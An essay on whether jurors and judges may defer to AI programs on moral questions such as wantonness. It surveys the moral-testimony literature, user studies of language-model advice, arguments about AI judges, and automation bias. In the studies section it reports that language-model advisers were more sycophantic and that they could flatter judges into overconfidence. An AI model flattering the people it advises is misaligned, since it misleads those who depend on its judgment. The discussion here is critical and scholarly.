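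Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, holds that the problem with moral deference concerns the character of the person who defers. As Hills describes his view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. A juror who accepts a program's verdict that an act was wanton might see nothing wanton in the facts and feel no indignation. Hills replies that a moral intuition can be just as disconnected from a person's other beliefs, and that accepting a true verdict could be a first step towards integrating it. The lack of indignation may even help a juror, since anger makes people more inclined to blame.

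The debate remains open. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) defends a moderate suspicion of moral testimony, but claims that explanations of what is wrong with relying on it all fail when based on understanding, emotion, virtue or autonomy.

### How a juror could tell that the program was reliable

The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggested in 2009 that the trouble lies in identifying moral experts. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather that follows, but people have to use their own moral judgment to check a moral adviser, because they have no independent access to the moral facts. Technicians can test an Alcotest on a solution of known strength, and a reviewer can compare a red-light camera's flags with video, but neither has an independent standard for checking a machine's verdict that someone acted wantonly.

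*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) questions whether the lack of an independent check explains the asymmetry. If that lack made it wrong to trust someone else's moral judgment, it would be equally wrong for a juror to trust her own. People also rely on each other's eyesight and arithmetic, which they can check only by looking and calculating for themselves. A moral adviser only has to be reliable on the question at hand, not right about every moral question.

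These replies work better for a friend than for a program. A juror may have known a friend for years and seen how he treats people. She could test the program on clear cases, such as a surgeon performing a risky but necessary operation, or a teenager dropping bricks from a bridge for fun. If it judged all of 100 randomly chosen clear cases correctly, she could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such cases was below 3%. But jurors would want its help with unclear cases, and the test would reveal little about those.

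Sliwa accepts part of this worry. She thinks testimony is an unreliable guide to any controversial question, moral or not. If equally distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner cannot settle the matter by believing one of them. Similarly, if sensible jurors agree on the facts and still disagree about wantonness, adopting the output of whichever program the court bought looks much like picking an art expert at random.

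*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that deferring to an epistemic peer (someone about as likely to be right as you are) is suspicious on any subject. This objection would not apply to a program that was clearly better than jurors at judging wantonness, but someone would first have to show that it was.

McGrath has since changed her emphasis. By 2011 she treated the difficulty of finding experts as only part of the explanation for the unease about moral deference. *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath 2026), the abstract of a talk, defends the view that a person who purely defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She defends this view against Sliwa and Williamson, the latter of whom dismissed the unease in 2025 as a parochial preference for autonomy. She also claims that this view handles cases of artificial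 moral advisers better than explanations based on authenticity do.

### The case for deferring

Sliwa argues that moral deference is common and mostly harmless. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. In another, a girl asks for advice because she can't tell whether her friends are teasing a classmate or bullying her. Self-interest may bias the couple, and loyalty may bias the girl. Thinking for longer might make things worse, because a biased person can reason her way out of good advice. Sometimes an adviser also has more practice at moral judgment, much as an experienced doctor has more practice at reading X-rays.

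Sliwa thinks that the examples philosophers find disturbing involve faults other than relying on moral advice. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is appalling that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he should make the call. In another, a woman takes all her hard moral decisions to her mother so that she can blame her mother when things go wrong. Sliwa says this woman is not really asking for moral advice, because she wants someone else to decide for her.

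Jurors could have either motive. A juror whose sister was once injured by a speeding driver might distrust her own reaction and sensibly want an impartial opinion. Another juror might adopt the program's verdict to avoid feeling responsible for sending someone to prison. Sliwa's argument supports the first juror but not the second, although their votes would look the same to an observer.

A program could also give reasons. Sliwa points out that testimony can help people understand why an act is wrong, for instance by telling them that it is cruel. A program that output "wanton, because he saw the pedestrian and accelerated" would give the juror something to check against the evidence and discuss with the other jurors. Hills would call this advice if the juror weighed it for herself. Sliwa thinks advice is one kind of testimony, and that people rely on it with more or less reflection depending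 on what they need.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that people must, other things being equal, minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert can be permissible, admirable or even required. His argument seems especially strong for jurors, since their mistakes harm other people. If a juror would misjudge wantonness in 20 cases out of 100 and the program in only 5, relying on her own judgment would produce 15 more wrong verdicts, which her moral understanding doesn't seem to excuse.

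But everything else may not be equal. Suppose, with the same invented error rates, that the juror's mistakes would be 3 wrongful convictions and 17 wrongful acquittals, while all 5 of the program's mistakes would be wrongful convictions. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, her mistakes have a total weight of 47 and the program's 50. The program would do slightly more harm even though it would be right more often. To apply Enoch's argument, the juror would need to know how often the program makes each kind of mistake, which nobody knows for wantonness, and she would need to decide how to weigh them, which is another moral judgment.

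Enoch also explains why deference seems "fishy" even when justified. Moral emotions respond to the particular features that make an act good or bad. A juror who judges for herself might condemn the driver because he hardly cared whether a pedestrian died, while a juror who defers condemns him for being wanton without responding to what made him so. Enoch adds that people generally dislike opaque evidence in moral matters, and a one-word output is highly opaque.

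Deference can be the right choice even when it is second best. Howell accepts that a person who cannot easily learn a moral fact for herself should perhaps almost always defer, though it would have been better to learn it without deferring. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) similarly argues, against Hills, that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

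### Whether the asymmetry depends on what moral judgments are

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, some people or machines could be better than others at identifying those facts, and deferring to them on whether an act was wanton should be no stranger than deferring to them on geography. McGrath therefore presents the unease about moral deference as a puzzle for realists. The puzzle does not refute realism, because a realist can say that it is hard to check how accurately a person or machine identifies moral facts, or that people should understand moral reasons as well as moral facts.

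Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. A simple version of this view easily explains the unease. If calling the driver wanton expresses disapproval of him, a juror who does not disapprove of him cannot sincerely say it just because a program produced the word. The program presumably has no disapproval to express either. At most, its output indicates the attitudes of the people whose writing or verdicts its developers used to train it.

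But simple expressivism faces Geach's objection, covered in the earlier discussion of recklessness, and Sliwa adds that it cannot account for moral disagreement. More sophisticated expressivists leave room for deference. Allan Gibbard holds that moral judgments express the acceptance of norms, and he allows that when one person finds a norm "independently credible", others can have a reason to accept it. Expressivism as such therefore does not explain why relying on moral testimony should be worse than relying on a signal log.

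Denying that anyone has moral knowledge would not explain the usual complaint about moral deference either. Hills notes that a person who thought nobody had such knowledge should stop making moral judgments, whereas the complaint is that people should make up their own minds.

Gibbard's condition of independence is a problem for language models. If a model learned its standards from what people have written, its agreement with public opinion is weak evidence that public opinion is right. This should worry a realist too. Realism and expressivism differ more over what a better program could achieve. A realist can allow that it might detect wantonness, while a simple expressivist would treat it only as a guide to how some group feels.

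Even a realist would find it hard to certify such a program neutrally. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. In the earlier example of the father driving a dying child to hospital, a tester who wanted to minimise expected deaths would approve a program that excused him, while one who thought parents may not impose such risks on strangers would reject it.

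### Rules, examples and reasons

Machines might also be incapable of moral judgment in the first place. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue this about weapons that select and attack targets without direct human control. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out one of their arguments roughly as follows:

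1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would eventually seem wrong in some case. Jonathan Dancy argued that moral judgment always depends on the particular case. For example, a driver who sounds his horn before a crossing may be warning pedestrians, which suggests concern, or ordering them out of his way, which suggests contempt.

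Danaher objects that machine learning may avoid the problem. Programmers can give a system many sample cases and let it find patterns, without anyone writing down moral principles. The argument then depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that people can state the principles, the first premise, that a machine can make moral judgments only if morality is codifiable, is doubtful, because a learning system doesn't need stated principles. If it means that some set of computer instructions could produce the right judgments, the first premise is much safer, since a trained system still runs on instructions. But the second premise, that morality isn't codifiable, then needs far more support, because McDowell and Dancy were criticising moral principles and not every possible computation.

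McDowell's concern still applies to learning systems in a weaker form. A system trained on thousands of reckless drivers might learn that high speed, a red light and a death usually go with the word "wanton". It could then misjudge the father if few drivers in its training data had good reasons for speeding. Whether a system handles new cases well is partly an empirical question, so the argument no longer shows that machines are incapable in principle. Purves and colleagues also mention views on which moral judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other. Danaher is wary of claims that no artificial system could have these capacities.

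A machine without moral judgment might still make fewer mistakes than a person. Danaher imagines a soldier who judges soundly but is slow to identify targets and chooses a morally inappropriate one 20% of the time. He compares the soldier with a weapon that cannot respond to moral reasons but chooses such a target only 5% of the time, and asks whether anyone should really prefer the soldier.

Purves and colleagues reply with a second argument, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does what morality requires. They compare autonomous weapons to soldiers who obey the laws of war but have no moral concern or act out of racial hatred. Many people would object to deploying such soldiers even if they attacked only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues accept that a weapon's advantages over human soldiers could be large enough to outweigh this objection. Simpson (2024),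 in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that their reasoning is unsound.

The right-reasons argument does fit the contrast between measurements and verdicts. A signal log needs no reasons to record a red light correctly, so nobody minds that it has none. The argument would apply most directly if a program's output settled whether the driver was wanton. If the output is only advice, the juror can still vote for the right reasons, but a verdict without reasons will not help her find them.

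A program could avoid moral judgment by making a prediction, such as "80% of local jurors would call this driver wanton," which a survey could check. A juror could learn from the prediction how her community uses the word and still disagree with the majority. In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) finds it fairly easy to imagine computers describing the law or predicting how others will interpret it. He argues that using the law as a source of moral guidance is different because the interpreter has to make moral judgments, and this may preserve a role for people unless computers can make those judgments too.

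### How people rate moral advice from language models

People often rate the moral reasoning of language models highly. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated evaluations from OpenAI's GPT-4 above those written by people on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When later asked to guess the source, they did better than chance. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

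"Correct" here means that participants thought the advice was correct. A well-organised answer may deserve a high rating for clarity and still reach the wrong conclusion, and neither study could independently check the conclusions. McGrath's original worry therefore applies to the raters as much as to a juror.

The named source of advice can also affect how people rate it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers gave participants the same moral advice but told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. Among participants who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT considered it more plausible but its source less authoritative.

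| Average rating from 0 to 6 | Attributed to ChatGPT | Attributed to a moral adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, with an argument | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility, without an argument | 3.49 | 3.13 |
| Authority, with an argument | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| Authority, without an argument | 2.29 | 2.83 |

The label cannot have made the advice better. But these ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and who rated it after making their own judgments. Some may have called it plausible to justify having followed it. The paper's main finding, that advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument, is more worrying for a court. If jurors behave the same way, adding reasons to the program's output would give them a chance to understand its verdict, but they might not use it.

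People who rate an adviser more highly do not always act differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups' donation decisions did not differ. However, only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, which complicates the comparison. The models shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. They were also more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the person they were advising, and participants rated sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative. A juror could likewise trust a program partly because it agreed with her.

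*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to separating persuasiveness from accuracy. Participants answered questions with a human or language-model adviser. Some advisers were helpful, and others gave mixed help. Participants then rated their adviser from 1 to 7.

| Adviser | Persuasive (average) | Reliable (average) | Incorrect (average) | Number of participants |
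|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, mixed help | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 53 |
| Person, helpful | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 70 |
| Model, mixed help | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 78 |
| Model, helpful | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 63 |

These ratings concern the adviser as a whole, not moral advice in particular, and the groups were fairly small. Participants noticed a difference in quality, since they rated advisers who gave mixed help as more often incorrect. Even so, they found the models that gave mixed help more persuasive than the human advisers who were helpful.

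## Who may condemn, and who may show mercy

Courts have good reason to distrust an adviser that persuades people even when its help is unreliable, but that reason would disappear if the adviser became accurate. Suppose tests had shown that a program was better than any jury at deciding whether a driver was reckless or wanton, and nobody disputed the tests. Some philosophers and lawyers would still want a person to decide, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

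### Calling a person to answer

In *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and later books, the philosopher Antony Duff describes a criminal trial as a process that calls a person to answer for an alleged wrong. The court accuses the defendant on behalf of his fellow citizens, listens to his reply, and condemns him only if the reply fails. Duff's account explains why courts do not try a defendant who is too mentally ill to understand the charge, even if prosecutors have overwhelming proof against him. The court cannot call him to answer because he is unable to do so.

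Applied to machines, the argument goes:

1. A conviction condemns a person and does not merely report that he committed an offence.
2. A court may condemn a person only after calling him to answer and considering what he says.
3. Only someone who understands what it is to do wrong can consider a moral reply.
4. A machine does not understand this.
5. Therefore a machine may not convict anyone, however accurate it is.

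The father who drove his dying child to hospital would tell the court that he knew he might hit someone but had to save his child. He would be asking the court to accept this as a justification. A program might treat the same words as just another input that makes a conviction more or less likely.

However, the argument requires only that a person hear the father, not that a person work out the verdict. A judge could listen to him and then announce the program's finding on the community's behalf, much as judges now pass sentence after jurors reach a verdict. The hearing would be a sham if his words could not affect the finding, but a program could use his testimony as an input and change its output. Anyone who still objects must think that being heard by a person matters apart from its effect on the result. That is plausible for a homicide conviction, which marks someone for life, but much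 less so for a red-light ticket. Most American criminal cases also end in guilty pleas, with little of the exchange that Duff describes, so his ideal counts against many existing courts as well as machines.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their case on equality. They expect the usual defence of human judgment, that people catch errors machines miss, to wear thin as technology improves. Their alternative is "role-reversibility", the idea that people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind:

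1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn.
2. Human jurors and judges could one day be defendants.
3. An AI judge could not.
4. Therefore replacing human judges with AI would violate democratic equality, even if the AI decided more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A human juror who condemns a driver will probably drive home afterwards, and she knows that other jurors could someday judge her. They think this knowledge gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule.

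*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023), a direct reply, accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility when humans judge. But it treats role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be restraint. A human judge who could never be a defendant might support harsh rules because they would never apply to her. A program has no comfortable position to protect, so it may not need the same check.

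Role-reversibility could also apply to the people behind the program. If legislators adopted the program for every driver, they and its developers could be judged by it too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a legislator who votes for a program is not looking at a particular defendant and imagining herself in his place. That is a real difference, but human judges also vary widely in how well they can imagine themselves in a defendant's place. A wealthy judge could legally be prosecuted for stealing food, but she may know that she never will be.

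### Someone to answer for a wrong verdict

A third argument concerns the person who makes the decision:

1. Convicting someone unjustly is a grave wrong, for which some person should bear responsibility.
2. When a machine decides a case, no person decides it.
3. Therefore no person bears responsibility for an unjust verdict by a machine.
4. Therefore machines should not give verdicts.

People have long thought that a verdict burdens the person who gives it. The historian James Whitman argued in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that the reasonable doubt rule originally served to reassure Christian jurors, who feared damnation if they convicted an innocent person. A juror who expects to live with her decision may examine the evidence more carefully.

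But modern law does little to hold fact-finders responsible. English courts stopped punishing jurors for their verdicts in the seventeenth century, and American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. If the jury wrongly convicts the driver, no juror will owe him anything, and each can tell herself that the other eleven agreed. He might have better remedies if a machine had given the verdict, because a legislature could make the developer or the state pay for errors.

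Many victims of injustice want someone to regret the decision as her own, and money cannot supply that. But someone who dreads responsibility may acquit a guilty person, or look for a machine whose output she can use as an excuse. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to a person only if she has to make up her own mind, because someone who signs whatever the program produces takes the blame without having made the decision.

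### Mercy and the prejudice that comes with it

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, extend their earlier argument to mercy. They trace the idea through ancient philosophy, from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca, and claim that role-reversibility makes mercy easier because the judge can see herself in the defendant. They also claim that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. One way to spell out the last claim is:

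1. Mercy is leniency that a person freely gives and the defendant has no right to demand.
2. If a rule grants leniency to everyone in a certain position, people in that position have a right to it.
3. A machine can be lenient only by following rules.
4. Therefore a machine cannot show mercy.

The second step explains why better programming would not help. If a program reduced the sentence of every defendant who was caring for a dying child, any such defendant who was denied the reduction could appeal, because the leniency would have become part of the law.

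But a shorter sentence benefits a defendant equally whether it counts as mercy or as an entitlement. If parents of dying children should receive lighter sentences, it seems better to reduce the sentences of all such parents than only of those who meet a sympathetic judge. One could also reply to the third step that a trained system need not follow stated rules, as explained in the earlier discussion of moral judgment. A machine still cannot easily reproduce the personal gesture of someone who is entitled to punish and chooses not to.

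Jury nullification gives this choice to ordinary citizens, who can use it to resist an unjust law or to deny a victim the law's protection. Before the American Civil War, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old, and the men later told a magazine that they had killed him.

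Discretion in sentencing carries the same danger. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a study of Georgia cases. The study reported that, after allowing for other factors, defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court upheld McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four, partly because it considered leniency an essential benefit of discretion.

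Suppose jurors spare ten out of every hundred defendants from one group and two out of every hundred from another, although the cases are equally deserving. Abolishing the jurors' discretion would treat the groups equally, but it would also mean punishing twelve more people in every two hundred. It would be better to let jurors keep the power and have researchers monitor how courts use it. Researchers can detect unequal mercy across many cases, though they cannot tell from this monitoring whether prejudice produced a particular acquittal.

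A court could keep the safety valves Roth wants without having people make the whole decision. It could let the program establish guilt and give jurors only the power to acquit. This would keep mercy and prevent jurors from convicting out of prejudice, though they could still acquit for that reason. It would also abandon Duff's demand, because the jurors could spare the driver but would have no part in deciding that he deserved condemnation.

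### The case for a better decision

People who favour machine decisions often reply that these arguments call for better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this the Better Decision Argument and takes the legal scholar Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) as her main example. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

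Huq points out that human judgment goes into every machine decision, because people design the system before anyone uses it. A right to a human decision would therefore have to mean a right to human judgment at a particular time, after the machine has classified someone. Both people and machines can be biased, he argues, and developers can try to correct a biased machine. An official can treat a person as a number just as a program can. Reviewing individual cases may help in the short term, but improving the system could do more good in the long run. Huq also considers mercy and discretion a weak basis for a general right to a human decision.

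One case that Huq discusses supports both positions. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor's file, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The error remained until a conscientious person looked into it. Huq can reply that correcting the software would protect later applicants, including those who never meet such a person. But Taylor needed help before anyone knew the software needed correcting.

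The title of Cary Coglianese's essay *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) states the general conclusion. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, not by whether it reasons as people do. He would compare it with the ordinary person it might replace, a standard he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". That comparison is fair for a court system because most defendants never appear before the best judge in the country. However, the quality of a written opinion is an uncertain guide to whether the decision was right, because mistaken machine output can be persuasive.

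Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve morally charged judgments, which he would not let machines make. Deciding whether the driver acted wantonly clearly involves such a judgment. Cox doubts that the exception will last, because she thinks it depended partly on what machines could not yet do. Huq wrote before language models could produce plausible moral arguments. If she is right, better programs would weaken the case for the exception.

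### What "better" leaves undecided

A program can be better by one reasonable standard and worse by another. Roth discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who had not reoffended, COMPAS had labelled Black people dangerous much more often than white people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that Black and white people with the same score posed the same risk. Both claims can be true, as these invented figures for two groups show.

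| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The program also identifies 60% of reoffenders in each group. Yet someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in Group A as in the other group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no program or human judge that wrongly labels some people can equalise all three measures. Roth reports Deborah Hellman's view that equal accuracy of the labels is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns beliefs rather than outcomes. A court has to decide which inequality matters more before it can call either program better.

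People may agree on all these figures and still not know which measure to prefer. Cox calls this normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. It differs from disagreement, because a person can be uncertain even when nobody disagrees with her. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its designers want, since the designers may not know what they should want. Cox uses the idea to argue against both sides of the debate about human decisions.

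### A judge who flips a coin

Cox first challenges the claim that people should decide because they can explain themselves and machines cannot. A person who loses in court may want to know what produced the decision and what justifies it. Cox says defenders of human judges want these two explanations to match, because otherwise the stated reasons are a poor guide to future cases and may conceal an improper motive. Many machine-learning systems cannot provide matching explanations, because nobody can follow their workings or see why the factors they use should matter.

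Cox argues that even a conscientious human judge may be unable to provide one. In her hypothetical case *Primo v. Turner*, a self-driving car with nobody inside is heading out of control towards a crowded junction, where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher in a nearby coffee shop, can use a flaw in the car's software to make it turn, but only to the right, where Primo is cycling. She does so, the car hits Primo, and he sues her for battery. Turner asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she acted out of necessity.

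The judge is 50% confident in each of two complete theories of what he ought to do. According to the first, Turner must pay, because necessity does not excuse using a person's body merely as a means of saving others. According to the second, public necessity is a complete defence. Under each theory, the other's ruling is an obvious and serious mistake.

| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
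|---|---|---|
| Primo wins because Turner used him as a mere means | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins because necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the judge admits that he flipped a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The first two rulings seem equally good to the judge, so Cox says that he may rationally flip a coin. If Turner wins the toss and the judge writes in his opinion that the coin decided the case, he issues the third ruling. He knows that ruling is wrong, because under both theories the case is not a matter of chance. He should therefore explain that necessity is a complete defence and leave out the coin. That reason is respectable, but it is not why Turner won. The same problem arises if he breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss.

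The example works only if the case is obvious under both theories. In many hard cases, a sensible theory would imply that the arguments are close, so a judge could admit her doubts without contradicting it. Cox accepts that judges sometimes disclose their uncertainty, though she thinks doing so has a downside. She also argues that the problem extends beyond perfectly balanced cases to more complicated ways of handling uncertainty.

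Her argument succeeds against a simple contrast between transparent people and opaque machines. Jurors, who normally give no reasons, weaken that contrast further. Duff's argument holds up better, because the judge in *Primo v. Turner* can hear both sides and reply to them, even if he does not reveal what finally determined his decision.

### Building in one answer

Cox next criticizes the Better Decision Argument. Someone who builds a machine judge in the usual way has to give it rules or an objective. A developer who is unsure which theory of judging is correct might choose the one that seems most likely. Cox identifies two errors in this approach, and versions of the collision case can illustrate both.

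Suppose a developer is 51% confident in a theory that treats the father's case as borderline and allows either verdict, and 49% confident in another that allows only acquittal. Acquittal is acceptable under both theories, so it is the safer choice. But a program that contains only the first theory might convict him.

The other error is to ignore what is at stake. Now suppose the developer is 90% confident that the law counts a certain driver's conduct as wanton and 10% confident that it does not. As before, count a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal:

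- Expected harm of convicting = 10% × 10 = 1.0
- Expected harm of acquitting = 90% × 1 = 0.9

The developer thinks a conviction is probably correct, but acquitting does slightly less expected harm. A program that follows only the more likely theory would convict.

Programming the uncertainty as well, by giving the machine both theories, her confidence in each, and the harm of each mistake, would avoid the errors in these examples. But the calculation assumed that both theories measure harm on the same scale. One theory might hold that convicting the driver violates a right and that no number of correct convictions could compensate for it, while the other might allow all mistakes to be weighed against each other. Cox says nobody has solved the problem of comparing such theories.

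Computer scientists have begun to design systems that are uncertain about their objectives. In an "assistance game," a machine tries to achieve a person's goal without knowing exactly what the goal is, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. Cox's argument therefore applies most clearly to machines with a single fixed objective, and she accepts that more flexible ones might have a place in court. Language models may reflect some human uncertainty because they learn from people who disagree, but Cox doubts that they would handle it in a principled way.

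She also suggests that judges could use language models to find weaknesses in their own moral reasoning. A judge who planned to convict the father might ask a model which other drivers her principle would condemn. The risks include flattery that makes her overconfident, and a gradual loss of skill if she relies on the model too often.

### How much to decide at once

Cox would ask how many decisions to make at once, which she calls the scope of choice, rather than whether people or machines decide better. A driver who resolves never to swerve for squirrels has decided thousands of future cases at once, which is sensible because she will have no time to reflect when one appears. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but they are rare in most places. Huq's approach could favour a machine that handles squirrels well even if a person would handle a kangaroo better.

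Criminal courts are different because they have time to consider the unusual case, and defendants may have nowhere else to take it. A narrow scope of choice lets a judge learn something about the father that changes her view of the rule. But deciding case by case also creates more opportunities for prejudice, and two judges may treat similar fathers differently. Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope and calls the problem very difficult.

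The scope can even change the verdict. Cox draws on Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who showed that a court of several judges may reach different results depending on whether it votes on each issue or on the whole case. Suppose three judges try the driver and decide by majority.

| | Was he aware of the risk? | Was it a gross deviation? | Was he reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
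| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the whole case, they acquit the driver by two votes to one. If they vote on each element separately, a majority finds each one and he is guilty. Now suppose the law lets a machine settle whether he was aware, and its answer is "yes". The third judge would have to accept this and would find the driver reckless, so the driver would be convicted by two votes to one. The machine's answer might be correct, in which case the conviction could be too. But letting a machine settle one factual question can decide the verdict even when people make all the evaluative judgments. In a jury that must be unanimous, the machine's answer would remove one juror's reason for holding out.

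### Whether people see an AI judge as fair

Courts also depend on people's willingness to accept their decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments to test whether ordinary people consider human judges fairer than AI judges. They also tested whether giving the parties a hearing or making the decision easier to interpret affected how people rated the proceedings.

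People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges overall. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people considered the AI proceedings no less fair than human ones. Human judges can also offer both, so these improvements do not by themselves favour AI, but they suggest that people care about procedural features that an AI court could adopt.

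In the experiments, people seemed to prefer human judges more because they expected them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted that an AI judge would let the parties speak or understand their point of view. If so, much of the preference might disappear once people believed that machines were more accurate. The public's intuition would then give little support to the arguments of Duff or of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, which are meant to apply even if a machine is perfectly accurate.

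These ratings measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a court as fair and entitled to decide, not whether it actually is. A town might trust a jury that always acquits its own residents, and a friendly interface might make people trust a program that convicts too many innocent drivers. A fair court can also be unpopular because it protects people the public dislikes. Perceptions still matter, because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. A government that introduced AI judges against strong public opposition might therefore do harm even if the judges were excellent. It could explain the system better or wait, but neither would help it answer a defendant who accepts that the program is accurate and still thinks that only another person has the right to condemn him.

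## How far judges and jurors defer to algorithms

A defendant who insists on a human judge gains little if automation bias leads the judge to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the early research on this bias was about pilots, but researchers have since run experiments on legal decisions and studied real judges who receive algorithmic advice. They have found less outright deference than many lawyers fear, although hardly anyone has tested judgments such as whether a defendant was reckless.

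A juror in the collision case could lose her own judgment in three ways:

- She could accept a false output. Suppose the signal log is wrong and three witnesses saw a green light, but she believes the log because it came from a computer.
- She could fail to look for contrary evidence. She might never wonder whether anyone had checked the signal's clock, because the log seems to settle the matter. That is a lapse even if the clock was right.
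- She could let a measured fact crowd out an unmeasured question. The 3.2 seconds and the 68 mph might impress her so much that she hardly considers whether the driver saw the light.

In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with an automated aid missed events that it failed to announce and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. A more accurate aid would cause fewer of these mistakes. But accurate evidence can still draw jurors' attention away from other evidence, and a log that everyone trusts may distract them the most.

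### Tribe's argument about identity and intent

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe described crowding out in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a response to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley. They had proposed that jurors combine statistical evidence with their other beliefs by multiplying odds, as in the earlier red-light camera example. They imagined a woman found dead after a violent quarrel with her boyfriend. The knife that killed her has a palm print like his, and one person in 1,000 would leave such a print. A juror who already thought there was a one in four chance that he had used the knife would start with odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 333 to 1, or a probability of 99.7%.

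Jurors might treat 99.7% as the probability that the defendant is guilty of murder, but someone could have framed him, or he could have stabbed the victim without meaning to kill. Tribe pointed out that it is much easier to quantify who did something than what the person knew or intended, so he expected mathematical proof to draw jurors' attention towards identity and away from the defendant's state of mind. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes his complaint that the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers tends to "dwarf" other evidence.

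Suppose the juror is 99.7% sure that the boyfriend stabbed the woman and 60% sure that, if he did, he meant to kill her. The juror should be about 60% sure that he is guilty of intentional killing. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about intent, and the print provides no evidence about that. A juror who treats 99.7% as the probability of guilt makes a serious mistake, even if she understands what the number measures.

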